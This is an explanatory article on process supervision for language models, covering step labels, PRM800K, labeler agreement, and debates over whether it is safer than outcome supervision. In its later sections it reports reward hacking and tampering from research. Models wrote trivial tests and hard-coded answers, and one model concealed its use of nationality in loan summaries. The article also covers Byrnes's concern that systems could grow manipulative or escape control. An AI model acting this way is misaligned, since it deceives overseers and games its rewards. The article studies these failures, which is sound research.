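# Does process supervision assume that people can reliably judge single reasoning steps?

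## What are people asked to judge in process supervision?

Process supervision is a method of training AI systems in which somebody reads a system's written reasoning and judges each step. Outcome supervision, the older and simpler alternative, gives feedback only on the final result, so it rewards any reasoning that ends in the right answer, regardless of the steps. Both methods apply mainly to language models, the systems behind chatbots, which work through hard problems by writing text before they answer. Researchers call this text a reasoning trace or a chain of thought.

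Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind compared the two methods on grade-school arithmetic problems in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI used harder mathematics in *Let's Verify Step by Step* and released PRM800K, a public dataset of about 800,000 judgments of single steps. In its announcement, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), OpenAI described the method's appeal in terms of human approval, saying that it trains a model to produce "a chain-of-thought that is endorsed by humans".

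Outcome supervision is cheap when a computer can check the result, either by comparing a final answer with an answer key or by running a program against a set of tests. Training on rewards of this kind has driven much of the recent progress in mathematics and code, according to a survey by Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, although people often still supply the answers and the tests. A single step has no answer key, and Lightman and colleagues saw no simple way to automate the judgment, so they paid labelers to read model-written solutions and judge them step by step.

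### What counts as a step

A step is one unit of a written solution, usually a line or short paragraph, that is judged separately. Layout determines where steps begin and end more than logic does. Uesato and colleagues split solutions at line breaks, and Lightman and colleagues trained their solution-writing model to start a new line for each step.

A solution's layout determines how much a labeler must check for each judgment, but it doesn't always divide the reasoning into single steps. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) collected solutions from twelve models for *PROCESSBENCH*, a test of error-finding. Some models split their work into fragments too short to be logically complete, and others put several inferences in one long paragraph. The researchers had another language model redo the breaks before any labeler saw the text.

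### One solution, two kinds of label

Lightman and colleagues illustrated their labeling screen with a problem about a fraction that equals 2/5 and whose denominator is 7 less than 3 times its numerator. The task is to find the numerator, which is 14, since 3 × 14 − 7 = 35 and 14/35 = 2/5. Suppose a model writes the following solution.

1. Let the numerator be x. The denominator is then 3x − 7, so x/(3x − 7) = 2/5.
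2. Cross-multiplying gives 5x = 2(3x − 7).
3. Expanding the bracket gives 5x = 6x − 7.
4. Subtracting 5x from both sides gives 0 = x − 7.
5. So x = 7, and the numerator is 7.

The slip is in step 3, which doubles the 3x and forgets to double the 7. The right-hand side should be 6x − 14.

Marking a solution for outcome supervision takes an instant. The answer key has 14 and the solution has 7, so the whole solution gets the label "incorrect", which doesn't show where the error is. In process supervision, a labeler accepts steps 1 and 2 and marks step 3 as wrong.

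Outcome and step labels can also differ when a solution reaches the right answer through a wrong step. Uesato and colleagues show a solution to a problem about a man who changes his face mask twice on each outing and goes out three times a day. The model correctly works out six masks a day, then writes that "there are 2 days in a day" and multiplies by two to get 12, the right answer for two days. Judged by its final answer alone, the solution would pass, but a labeler reading the steps should not accept it.

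People cannot read everything a model writes during training, so researchers train a second model, the reward model, to predict people's labels and then use it to score new solutions. An outcome reward model (ORM) learns only from whether the final answer was right, while a process reward model (PRM) learns from judgments of the steps. Both can produce a score after every step, as they did in the DeepMind study, so the difference is in their training labels. For the fraction solution, the DeepMind ORM would train on the label "incorrect" for all five steps, including two whose algebra is correct. The PRM would train on "correct" for steps 1 and 2 and "incorrect" from step 3 on.

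### After the first mistake

Steps 4 and 5 are hard to label because they follow correctly from a wrong equation. Given 5x = 6x − 7, it follows that 0 = x − 7 and that x = 7. A labeler who checks only whether each line follows from the one before should pass both steps, while one who checks whether each line is true of the fraction in the problem should fail both. Zheng and colleagues describe the same difficulty in a solution that computes x = 2 instead of x = 3 and then works correctly from that value. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) presents this as a choice between judging a step's local correctness and judging its contribution to the final answer, and resolves it by discarding every step after the first wrong one.

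Most datasets use some version of first-error labeling, in which the labeler marks the earliest wrong step and judges nothing after it. For most of PRM800K, labelers stopped at the first step they marked negative. Lightman and colleagues had two further reasons for this rule. It simplified their comparison with outcome supervision, because both methods show that a bad solution contains a mistake and process supervision adds only its location. It also limited the labelers' work. Without an answer key, a labeler already has to look for the first mistake to decide whether a solution is correct, so marking where it occurs adds little work.

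Uesato and colleagues also asked only for the first major mistake, but they then labeled every later step as incorrect. Each label therefore describes the solution up to that step rather than the step alone. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) explicitly adopts this definition, so once an error has occurred, every longer stretch of the solution contains an error too. The definition doesn't allow for recovery. Even if step 4 had gone back and replaced the 7 with 14, the solution so far would still count as containing an error.

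Some newer datasets also label the steps after a mistake, but their rules differ. *Hard2Verify* (2025), a set of judged solutions to open-ended problems in advanced mathematics, counts a step as wrong if it is derived from a wrong step, even when its logic is sound. *AudioProcessBench* (2026), which covers reasoning about sound recordings, labels a later step as a propagated error if it rests on the earlier mistake, and as correct if it retracts the mistake or does not rely on it. Step 4 of the fraction solution would therefore get no label in PRM800K, "incorrect" in the DeepMind data and in *Hard2Verify*, and "correct" under a rule that looked only at local logic. Because labelers did not all follow the same rules, figures for how well they do on different datasets may not be directly comparable.

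### Positive, negative and neutral

PRM800K has three labels, which Lightman and colleagues define in two slightly different ways. In the body of the paper, a positive step is correct and reasonable, a negative step is incorrect or unreasonable, and a neutral step is ambiguous, for example because it is subtly misleading or is a poor suggestion that is still technically valid. In the appendix on labeling instructions, a neutral step is appropriate, reasonable, correct and easy to verify. A positive step meets those criteria and also makes progress, and any other step is negative.

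A line such as "I need to find the numerator" is neutral under the appendix's wording because it is true but makes no progress. A subtly misleading line is neutral under the first description but could well be negative under the appendix's. The appendix also counts a true step as negative if its computations are hard to verify, so labelers were judging how a step would seem to a sensible reader as well as whether it was right.

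### From step scores to one score

Comparing whole solutions requires combining a PRM's step scores into a single number, which Lightman and colleagues did by multiplying them. Each score is the model's estimate of the probability that a step is acceptable, so the product represents the probability that all the steps are. First-error labeling suits this method because a step gets a label only if every earlier step has passed. The PRM therefore learns how likely a step is to be right given that the earlier ones are, and such conditional probabilities can be multiplied.

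Suppose the five steps of the fraction solution get invented scores of 0.98, 0.95, 0.10, 0.60 and 0.70. Their product is about 0.04. A correct solution with scores of 0.98, 0.95, 0.96, 0.97 and 0.97 has a product of about 0.84, so it ranks far higher. The exact scores of steps 4 and 5 in the fraction solution hardly matter, because they can't raise the product after step 3 has scored 0.10.

Multiplying the step scores penalizes longer solutions. Five steps at 0.97 each give 0.86, while twenty give 0.54, although no single step is more doubtful. Taking the lowest step score instead of the product avoids this. Lightman and colleagues tried both rules, each with neutral steps counted as positive and then as negative. In all four versions, the top-ranked solution had the right final answer on between 77.4% and 78.2% of test problems, so the choice made little difference for picking answers.

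In the simplest use of the scores, a model writes many solutions to one problem (up to 1,860 in the OpenAI study, 96 in DeepMind's) and the reward model selects among them. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes two other uses. In guided search, the PRM scores partial solutions while the model is still writing, so that the system can drop weak approaches early. In reinforcement learning, the scores serve as rewards that change the model itself. Uesato and colleagues did this by generating 96 candidates for each next step, keeping the one with the highest PRM score, and repeating this until the solution was complete. They then trained the model to imitate the results. OpenAI's experiments did not include reinforcement learning. When a labeler makes a mistake, selection may promote a bad solution, but reinforcement learning may also teach the model to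 repeat whatever the labeler let through.

### Agreement, kappa and alpha

A common way to check labelers is to give the same steps to two or more of them and measure their agreement, which is the share of judgments that match. When most steps are correct, this share makes labelers look more reliable than they are.

Suppose two labelers judge the same 100 steps. Both call 85 steps correct and 5 wrong. On the other 10, each labeler flags 5 steps that the other passed, so they agree on 90% of steps. But each labeler calls 90% of steps correct. Two people labeling at random at that rate, without reading the steps, would both choose "correct" 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9) and both choose "wrong" 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1), so they would agree on 82% of steps.

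Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If p_o is the observed agreement and p_e the agreement expected by chance, then

kappa = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44.

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what guessing would give. The two labelers' kappa is only 0.44, despite 90% agreement, because each flagged ten steps and only five of them were the same. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* (Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix, 2025) gives a medical example in which two obstetricians classify 20 fetal heart recordings and agree on 17 of them, or 85%. Their kappa is higher, at 0.69, because they call far more of the cases abnormal (30% and 45%), so chance would produce much less agreement. Real step labels can also be mostly "correct", like those in the invented example. About 73% of the steps in PRM800K are correct, and two labelers guessing at that rate would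 agree about 61% of the time.

Krippendorff's alpha is similar to kappa and uses the same scale. It works with any number of labelers and with missing judgments, so it suits projects where each labeler sees only part of the data. Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025), in *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, warn that kappa depends so heavily on how common each category is that values from different studies can be compared only roughly.

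They also separate reliability, the consistency of judgments, from validity, which needs some outside standard. Two labelers who both overlook the missing 14 in 6x − 7 agree perfectly but are both wrong. In this example, they could tell from the answer key that a solution ending in 7 contains an error, but not which step to mark.

### Where human judgment enters

The labeler's verdict on a step is the most visible human judgment in process supervision, but people make decisions all along the way. In the order in which the work proceeds:

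1. People write the problems and the answer keys, and often a reference solution, a full worked solution known to be correct. DeepMind's labelers saw the reference solution. OpenAI's saw only the final answer, because the researchers did not want to bias them toward one path.
2. Researchers decide which solutions labelers see. Lightman and colleagues mostly chose solutions that had a wrong final answer and a high score from their current PRM, so a labeler usually faced a plausible solution with a mistake in it.
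3. Researchers set the step boundaries and write the instructions, including the meaning of "neutral" and the treatment of steps after an error.
4. Researchers judge some solutions themselves and use the results to test the labelers. For the main phase of PRM800K, candidates labeled 30 screening questions and had to match the researchers' labels at least 75% of the time. Further test questions, mixed into the ordinary work, served to remove labelers whose quality slipped.
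5. Labelers judge the steps. This is the point that later methods try hardest to do without; *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), for one, trains a PRM with neither step labels nor an answer key.
6. Somebody deals with disagreement and doubtful data. Uesato and colleagues dropped the work of labelers who agreed poorly with others, along with problems that labelers had flagged as ambiguous, and lost about 20% of their data that way. For the smaller set on which they checked their reward models, they settled the disagreements themselves.
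7. Researchers choose how to turn labels into scores, by product or minimum and with neutral steps on one side or the other. From here the PRM works without them.
8. People return at the end if anyone wants to know whether the reasoning is sound as well as the answer. To measure this, Uesato and colleagues had labelers go through 200 solutions with correct final answers from each of ten models, looking for wrong steps that the answer key could not reveal.

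## What does the case for process supervision assume about its judges?

The argument for process supervision came before the main experiments on it. Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun made the argument in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, an essay published in April 2022 by Ought, a research organization that was building an AI research assistant. In the forum version, Ought credits anything new in the essay mainly to Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, and Jonathan Uesato, later the first author of the DeepMind study. The DeepMind and OpenAI researchers both cite the essay.

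Stuhlmüller and Byun observe that people often trust a result because of how somebody reached it. For example, archaeologists have no known answer to check against when they date the first stone tools, so they reason from the sediment the tools lay in, including the record of the Earth's magnetic field in its minerals. Stuhlmüller and Byun wanted people to be able to trust AI systems in the same way on tasks such as forecasting a policy's effects over decades, where data on outcomes are expensive or impossible to get.

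Their method breaks a long task into short ones that make sense separately, an idea called factored cognition, and has people demonstrate or judge each one. One of their examples is the question of whether to take iron supplements. The steps include searching for studies, checking whether each was a randomized trial on people similar to the person asking, discarding those that weren't, and summarizing the rest. A person could judge any of these steps without learning whether the supplements helped.

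The essay's safety argument is that an outcome measure can't fully separate things that seem good from things that are good. Ought expects training to eventually produce a system that compromises sensors or corrupts institutions if a capable system can raise its score more easily that way than by doing the task. A system built from parts whose roles people understand might avoid this, an approach the essay calls "safety by construction".

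Uesato and colleagues recommended outcome feedback wherever a reliable and complete measure exists and process feedback elsewhere. They described the safety motives for process feedback as "yet to be empirically validated". Lightman and colleagues went further and called process supervision "inherently safer" because it rewards good reasoning directly instead of using results as a proxy for it. They also argued that, because most solutions to a hard problem contain an error somewhere, a reward model learns much more from being told where the error is than from being told only that the solution is wrong. Their process-supervised reward model also picked more right answers than the outcome-supervised one, so they wrote of a "negative alignment tax", meaning that the safer method improved performance instead of reducing it. They did not know whether this would hold outside mathematics.

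### Five premises

None of the three groups lists what it assumes about people and their judgments, but the full argument needs at least five premises:

1. The task divides into steps that mean something on their own.
2. A person can tell a sound step from an unsound one without seeing the result.
3. Sound steps add up to a sound whole.
4. The written steps are what produced the answer.
5. The reward model judges steps nobody has labeled as people would judge them.

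Stuhlmüller and Byun call dividing the task "the fundamental problem to solve". Giving the parts sensible names is not enough. They give the example of MuZero, a game-playing system with one network that looks like a model of the world. Its developers trained all its networks together to maximize reward, so that network need not represent anything a person would recognize. Parts that start out meaningful can also lose their meaning if developers later tune them all against one overall score. Ought expected strong pressure to tune systems this way and hoped that process-based systems would reject such changes to themselves. In the comments on *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, one reader asked why anybody maintaining a commercial system would build in that refusal. Another doubted that people have the right processes to hand over.

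Someone who judges a step without seeing its result has to predict whether it will help. In the essay's example of a business adviser, the system learns to imitate decisions that look good to a supervisor beforehand, not those that turned out to be profitable. Labelers in the early mathematics experiments did not have to rely on prediction alone, because they could see either a reference solution or the final answer. DeepMind's definition of a major mistake even included any step that would have to be undone before the solution could succeed, which is easier to recognize for someone who knows how the solution should proceed. Uesato and colleagues point out that a person who appears to be evaluating a step may really be relying on its outcome.

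A deductive proof is sound by definition if every step is sound, meaning that it follows from what came before. But in the review of iron supplements, every step could be reasonable and the summary still wrong if researchers rarely publish trials that found no benefit. Small error rates also accumulate. If each approved step has a 99% chance of being sound, independently of the others, a chain of 100 approved steps has only a 37% chance of being sound throughout. Uesato and colleagues warn that innocuous-looking decisions can have large effects in aggregate. They raise this as a problem for people who monitor outcomes, but it is at least as much a problem for people who approve decisions one at a time.

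Vendrov, commenting on the essay, questioned whether readable parts make a large system easier to understand. He thought that if he knew what outcome a machine-learning system had been optimized for, he could predict its failures better than those of an equally capable program with thousands of lines of human-written code. If so, limited human supervision might be better used to specify the outcome. Another reader replied that a system optimized only for an outcome may behave unexpectedly in conditions unlike those in training.

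Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objected to the premise about written steps. In *Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision"* (2023), he examined a version of process supervision that he had learned from Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. In this version, an AI system thinks in isolation, prints a proposed step, and thinks again, while people audit some of the proposals. Byrnes noted that the printed steps look like a process but that each one is the outcome of hidden thinking, so the label "process-based" seemed to him "almost a shell game". Stuhlmüller and Byun had suggested limiting how much unreadable computation happens between readable states. Karnofsky's version has no such limit, so the system could think privately for five hours before proposing to send an email. Uesato and colleagues likewise cautioned that most of a language model's reasoning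 may happen inside the network and not in the text.

Finally, the reward model has to extend labelers' judgments to steps they never saw. Lightman and colleagues relied on this when they used their largest PRM in place of labelers to train smaller ones. They also corrected the PRM by retraining it on labels for solutions that it had scored highly but that had wrong answers. This correction requires an answer key, which doesn't exist for the forecasts and policy decisions that Stuhlmüller and Byun had in mind.

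### Which claim needs which premise

Advocates make several claims for process supervision, and some ask far less of labelers than others.

| Claim | Premises it relies on | What labelers must be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| Step labels train better reward models | Meaningful steps; a reward model that extends the labels | Be right more often than not about each kind of step, with the answer in view if necessary |
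| The system's reasoning is readable | Meaningful steps; also that the written steps produced the answer, if they are to explain it | Approve only what they understand |
| The system stays safe under heavy optimization | All five | Have no blind spots in common |
| The system performs as well as one trained on outcomes | Meaningful steps; judgment without the result; sound steps making a sound whole | Understand the best available methods |
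| The system gains nothing by tampering with later feedback | Separate steps, with no reward passing back from later ones | Judge without seeing real consequences, even if they judge badly |

The claim about reward models can hold even if labelers make many errors, as long as the errors are random. If labelers give the wrong verdict on 20% of steps, whatever the step contains, they will pass 80% of sound steps and 20% of unsound ones. A PRM that learns to predict their verdicts will score sound steps at about 0.8 and unsound ones at about 0.2. These scores are less extreme than they should be, but sound steps still score higher. With an error rate of e, the two scores are 1 − e and e, so sound steps score higher as long as e is below one half. More labels make the estimates more precise, and voting removes some of the errors. If three labelers are each right 80% of the time and make their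 mistakes independently, their majority verdict is right about 90% of the time.

However, random error makes multiplying step scores penalize long solutions more. If each sound step scores 0.8, a correct solution with 20 steps scores about 0.01. A solution with four sound steps and one unsound step that scores 0.2 gets 0.8⁴ × 0.2, or about 0.08, so it ranks higher. Using the lowest step score instead still ranks the correct solution first, at 0.8 against 0.2.

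Voting can't correct errors that all the labelers share. If they all accept the same kind of faulty step, such as dividing by a quantity that might be zero, the PRM learns to accept it too, and more labels only increase its confidence.

Optimization also makes a shared error matter much more than its frequency suggests. Imagine that a model writes 100 solutions to a hard problem. One is correct, one contains a flaw that labelers always miss, and 98 contain flaws that they catch. A reward model that has learned to judge exactly as the labelers do will give the correct solution and the one with the missed flaw the same top score. On problems like this one, it will therefore select the flawed solution half the time, even though the labelers judge 99% of the solutions correctly. Reinforcement learning would then strengthen the flawed argument as much as the correct one, and if the flawed argument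 is easier to produce, it may replace the correct one.

For this reason, the claim that process supervision is "inherently safer" depends on a condition about the judges' blind spots, which neither high average accuracy nor high kappa can establish. Byrnes accepts that audits train a system to print steps that look better than they are. He expects the system's explanations of its steps to become more elaborate over time, then subtly manipulative, and finally false in places where the auditors can't check. But he tentatively agrees with Karnofsky that such flattering proposals are much less dangerous than a system that manipulates people into helping it escape their control.

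### Can labelers approve methods they don't understand?

Process supervision requires the most knowledge from labelers when it has to compete with outcome-based training. Uesato and colleagues wrote that process-based approaches both "require and facilitate" human understanding, and illustrated the requirement with computer chip design. Engineers can train a system to lay out a chip by measuring the area and power consumption of the result, without knowing much about how to lay one out. To reward the individual design decisions, they would need detailed expert knowledge. Uesato and colleagues concluded that process-based methods can compete in general only if people's understanding improves, whether through AI assistance, training, better tools or work with experts. Stuhlmüller and Byun acknowledged that in computer vision and language processing, systems trained end to end had displaced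 more structured ones.

When DeepMind's program AlphaGo played the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, top players at first took move 37 of one game, played by AlphaGo, for a blunder. It later proved to be brilliant. A labeler who judged the move before seeing how it turned out would probably have marked it wrong.

Byrnes thinks the difficulty extends to ordinary work. Suppose a system designing an airplane proposes to email a supplier about the temperature at which it tempers its steel bolts. This might be an excellent idea, but an auditor would need to know a great deal about the project so far to tell. Because the system optimizes only for approval, the auditor has to do more than confirm that the proposal is reasonable, and must be able to pick it out of a thousand or a million similar ones as the one that moves the project forward. In Byrnes's other example, the system asks to spend $225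 on a laser safety standard because it is unsure of a rule, and the auditor can't see whether it really is unsure. Byrnes concluded that the alignment tax for very capable systems might be "potentially infinite", meaning that they could do nothing of significance. His conclusion rests on his expectation that future AI will center on reinforcement learning and planning, and he said that it might not carry over to language models.

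The best reply to Byrnes is that evaluating a plan is usually easier than producing one. In *MONA*, a Google DeepMind paper, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) also prove a result that bears on his prediction that such a project would go worse than if the supervisor did the work herself. The result concerns a system that always takes the step with the highest sum of immediate reward and approval. If the approval for each step equals the value of the resulting position were the supervisor to take over from there, the system will do at least as well as the supervisor would have done alone. The proof assumes that the supervisor can estimate these values correctly, but Byrnes thinks an auditor from outside the project would lack the knowledge to do so. The disagreement is thus largely about how much context a judge can reasonably acquire.

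### The argument that survives poor judges

One safety argument for process supervision does not depend on labelers being right. It concerns tampering, in which a system changes the source of its feedback instead of doing its task. Uesato and colleagues imagine an assistant trained to maximize its users' total satisfaction over time. Training could reward it for shifting users toward preferences that are easier to satisfy. If users instead rate each action separately, and later ratings never count toward earlier actions, an action that changes a user's preferences earns nothing from the change, even if the user's ratings are often mistaken.

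Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, had made a version of this argument precise. In their model, the feedback that reaches the system is a person's true approval of an action plus an offset that depends on the state of the world. A system that presses a button to add 10 to every score has raised the offset. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards the sum of approval and offset, so it favors pressing the button whenever the gain exceeds the approval lost. The researchers' remedy was to draw two actions independently from the system's current policy, carry out one, and ask for approval of the other, called k. In a simple version of the method, the average training update is then

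E[(approval of k + offset) × ∇ log π(k)] = E[approval of k × ∇ log π(k)].

Here π(k) is the probability that the system chooses k, and ∇ log π(k) is the direction in which to adjust the system to make k more likely. The offset cancels out because it is the same for every k and these directions average to zero. Tampering may still occur, but training does not reinforce it.

The researchers tested this in a simulated room where an agent collected apples and the position of some movable blocks stored its score. An agent trained in the ordinary way tampered with the blocks in 78% of episodes. The rate fell to 18–26% for agents trained on approval of the actions they took, and to 6–12% when the judged action was separate from the action taken. The lowest rate matched that of an agent whose rewards were out of reach, which disturbed the blocks in 6% of episodes. Penalizing tampering directly did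 not work, because an agent trained against an automatic tampering detector learned to move the blocks a little at a time and tampered in 84% of episodes. All the approval signals came from a program with access to the true rewards, so the experiment did not show what happens with fallible judges. The proof also assumes that tampering affects every score equally.

Farquhar and colleagues came closer to testing that. In their method, MONA, the reward for a step combines its immediate reward with an overseer's opinion of how useful it will be later, and training optimizes each step only for its own reward. In a comment on Farquhar, Lindner and Shah's post about the paper, Byrnes asked whether this was the idea he had analyzed in 2023, and one of the researchers confirmed that it was.

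In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code, which the researchers scored on those tests. The feedback on the tests covered whether they were valid and correct, but not whether they were thorough. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write trivial tests and poor code that passed them. With MONA and the same feedback, it scored lower on its own tests but higher on good tests that the researchers had kept back. In another experiment, a model summarized loan applications and then decided on them from its summaries, with a penalty for mentioning the applicant's nationality. The researchers had constructed the data so that nationality predicted the right decision perfectly and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model made near-perfect decisions without mentioning nationality, because it described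 the same finances in a warmer or colder tone depending on where the applicant came from. The MONA model made the right decision about 70% of the time, and changing an applicant's nationality made no difference.

The overseers in both experiments missed important behavior, but MONA still prevented it. The researchers also added random noise to the approval signal in a simple grid game, where an agent could cheat by blocking a camera. The noise made the agent less reliable at its task. Training the agent to look a few steps ahead restored good performance without the cheating, but training it to look further ahead brought the cheating back.

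The protection depends on how developers use the labels. In the experiments, ordinary reinforcement learning received the same rewards for individual steps as MONA but still produced cheating, because it also credited early steps with later rewards. DeepMind's 2022 training procedure avoided this problem by treating each step as a separate episode. A procedure that rewarded a whole solution for the product of its step scores would not avoid it, because an early step could then raise the reward by making later steps look better.

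Approval must also be independent of what actually happens next. When Farquhar and colleagues replaced the overseer's opinion in the loan experiment with the result of letting a fixed copy of the model finish the task, the hidden use of nationality returned. They therefore exclude step rewards worked out backward from outcomes. The overseer may spend thousands of hours on research or consult a prediction market, but may not wait for the actual outcome before judging a step.

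Removing the reward for a behavior doesn't guarantee that the behavior won't occur, either. Byrnes argues that a system trained to predict audits would learn to anticipate the future, because auditors care about the future, and might acquire lasting goals of its own in the process. Those goals would help it pass audits in familiar situations, so training would not remove them. Farquhar and colleagues concede that a harmful plan might also happen to look best to people at every step.

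The formal analysis in *MONA* finds that a system trained this way has no incentive to influence later states or rewards, but still has one to influence the approval it receives for the current step, for instance by persuading a rater that a useless action will help. In the programming experiment, the model sometimes wrote code that simply listed the expected answer to each test. *MONA* recommends making each step no larger than people can evaluate accurately, so the reliability of the labelers still limits how much a system can safely do between judgments.

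## Did the first experiments test that assumption?

DeepMind's 2022 study and OpenAI's 2023 study both tested whether step labels lead to better models, but neither measured how well people judge steps without help. Both teams wanted good labels, so they chose their labelers carefully and showed them part or all of the solution. Any conclusion about human judgment drawn from the results depends heavily on that help.

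### Arithmetic at DeepMind

Uesato and colleagues used a language model with 70 billion parameters and GSM8K, a public set of grade-school word problems with whole-number answers. They measured two kinds of error. Final-answer error is the share of problems a model answers incorrectly, which a program can count. Trace error is the share of right answers that rest on at least one wrong step, as in the problem about face masks, and the researchers needed labelers to identify those answers.

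The researchers gave the most outcome-based model five worked examples in its prompt, then trained it on those of its own solutions that reached the right answer. They trained the simplest process-based model to imitate the full solutions that people had written for GSM8K, and counted this as process supervision although nobody judged the steps. Labelers' judgments entered the training only through the PRM, which was trained on 9,856 step labels from 1,560 solutions. Because that set was so small, the researchers started the PRM from their finished ORM rather than from scratch.

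Each model generated 96 solutions per problem, and either a reward model or a majority vote (the most common answer) selected the final answer. The table gives three values for trace error because two labelers checked each solution.

| Training | Selection | Final-answer error | Trace error: flagged by both | Trace error: average | Trace error: flagged by at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 7.9% | 19.8% | 31.7% |
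| Imitation of human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 4.8% | 11.4% | 18.0% |
| Reinforcement learning on final answers | ORM | 16.6% | 2.1% | 12.4% | 22.8% |
| Imitation | ORM | 14.8% | 0.6% | 4.4% | 8.3% |
| Imitation | PRM | 14.1% | 0.5% | 3.5% | 6.5% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning with the ORM | ORM | 12.7% | 0.0% | 3.4% | 6.8% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning with the PRM | PRM | 12.9% | 0.5% | 3.8% | 7.1% |

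Without a reward model, outcome and process supervision had similar final-answer error rates, 23.5% and 22.3%. Their rates of trace error, meaning errors in the reasoning, differed more, at 19.8% for outcome supervision and 11.4% for process supervision. The abstract reports that trace error fell from 14.0% to 3.4%, but the 14.0% comes from earlier researchers' work with PaLM-540B, a different and much larger model.

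The 3.4% trace error rate is weak evidence that labelers' judgments make good training data, because the model that achieved it was trained with the ORM, which was itself trained without step labels. (The paper's conclusion attributes the figure to imitation with PRM selection, but the results give 3.5% for that combination.) Replacing the ORM with the PRM made little difference anywhere in the table, and the researchers warn of significant noise in the trace error rates.

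Uesato and colleagues also found a possible reason the ORM did so well: its predictions matched the labelers' verdicts on 85% of steps but its own training labels on only 77%. They suspect that a model can learn to recognize a correct step more easily than it can work out the answer internally. They caution that this may be peculiar to mathematics, where wrong steps seldom lead to right answers. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also found that training on outcomes can teach a model to check steps, but the effect was weaker in agent tasks, where a model takes a series of actions, than in mathematics.

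### Two labelers who flagged different solutions

Labelers therefore mattered more to DeepMind's result for measuring it than for training the models. To join the pool, candidates had to find the first major mistake in at least three of four solutions to grade-school arithmetic problems. These were clear cases, on which three of the researchers had agreed unanimously, and 21 of 91 candidates joined.

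The researchers then gave 20% of the training problems to more than one labeler and removed the work of four people who agreed with others less than 75% of the time. When the researchers checked the disagreements, those four had usually been wrong. The remaining labelers agreed on the first wrong step 92% of the time, with a kappa of 0.915. Uesato and colleagues note that this agreement is slightly overstated because they measured it on the same problems they had used to decide whom to remove.

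For the trace error rates, labelers checked solutions whose final answers were right. They still had the reference solution, but could no longer infer a mistake from a mismatched answer. Agreement on whether the whole solution was sound fell to 87%, with a kappa of 0.34. The two kappas aren't directly comparable, since one concerns the location of an error and the other a yes-or-no verdict. But 87% agreement with a kappa of 0.34 implies that chance alone would have produced about 80% agreement. The researchers' explanation is that a solution with a wrong answer often contains a fairly clear-cut mistake, while errors behind a right answer can be more subtle.

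The ranges in the table show how this disagreement affects the results. For the most outcome-based model, at least one labeler flagged 31.7% of solutions but both flagged only 7.9%, and the published 19.8% is the average of the two. For the best model, at least one labeler flagged 6.8% of solutions and both flagged 0.0%, so every flag behind the headline figure of 3.4% came from one labeler on a solution the other had passed.

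If all those flags were false alarms, the model's true trace error could be zero. If they were all correct, it was at least 6.8%, and each labeler missed at least half of the errors. The lack of overlap doesn't show which is closer to the truth, because two people who each flagged 3.4% of 200 solutions at random would usually have no flags in common. Their expected overlap is about 0.2 solutions.

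The true error rate could be above even the upper end of a range, because both labelers can miss the same error. Suppose that for the most outcome-based model every flag was correct, each labeler flagged 19.8% of solutions, and they found errors independently, with all errors equally easy to spot. The second labeler then caught 7.9 of every 19.8 flawed solutions that the first one caught, or 40%. If each labeler's 19.8% was only 40% of the flawed solutions, about half of all solutions were flawed. These assumptions are surely too simple, but the estimate shows how far the true rate could be from the published one.

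Labelers flagged some steps that were correct. Uesato and colleagues printed five randomly chosen solutions from the most outcome-based model, all of which had right answers but flagged steps. They considered one of the five correct, and its labeler had apparently objected to a blank line before the final answer.

The broad comparison between models is more reliable than any single rate. The most outcome-based model had more flawed solutions than the best model under both ways of counting. Even its rate of errors flagged by both labelers (7.9%) is higher than the best model's rate of errors flagged by either labeler (6.8%). Imitation also produced fewer flawed solutions than reinforcement learning based on final answers under both counts. The comparison may still be biased, because models that imitated GSM8K's human solutions probably wrote in a similar style. Labelers had one of those solutions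 on screen as a reference and may have found familiar-looking steps easier to accept.

The reference solution did influence labelers in another task. At first, DeepMind asked them to write a corrected version of each wrong step. Some corrections stayed too close to the reference solution even when the model had taken a different but valid approach, and the researchers dropped the task.

### Competition mathematics at OpenAI

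Lightman and colleagues moved to MATH, a dataset of harder, competition-style problems, and used models built on GPT-4 and far more labels. Their labelers produced 1,085,590 step labels on 101,599 solutions. After the researchers removed quality-control work and cases that labelers could not complete, about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions remained for training.

On 500 test problems, the PRM chose a solution with the right final answer 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the ORM and 69.6% for majority voting. The PRM's lead was wider when there were more solutions to choose from. On 234 questions from physics, chemistry, calculus and competition exams that were newer than the models' original training data, the PRM scored 72.9%, the ORM 63.8% and majority voting 61.3%.

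These comparisons don't isolate the effect of step labels, because the two models trained on different solutions. The ORM's training set had 100 randomly drawn solutions per problem. It was about ten times larger than the PRM's set and shared no solutions with it. The PRM's set consisted mostly of solutions that looked convincing but had wrong answers. Lightman and colleagues acknowledge that the two sets are not directly comparable and describe each as their best attempt with that form of supervision.

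The score also measures a different ability from finding wrong steps. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained a smaller PRM on PRM800K and tested both abilities. When it picked one of eight solutions, it averaged 64.9% across seven mathematics benchmarks, slightly worse than the 66.2% from majority voting. Yet it was much better at locating errors than PRMs the team had trained on larger sets of automatic labels. It scored 56.5 on PROCESSBENCH, whose score combines the share of first errors located with the share of correct solutions accepted, while two of those PRMs each scored 40.2.

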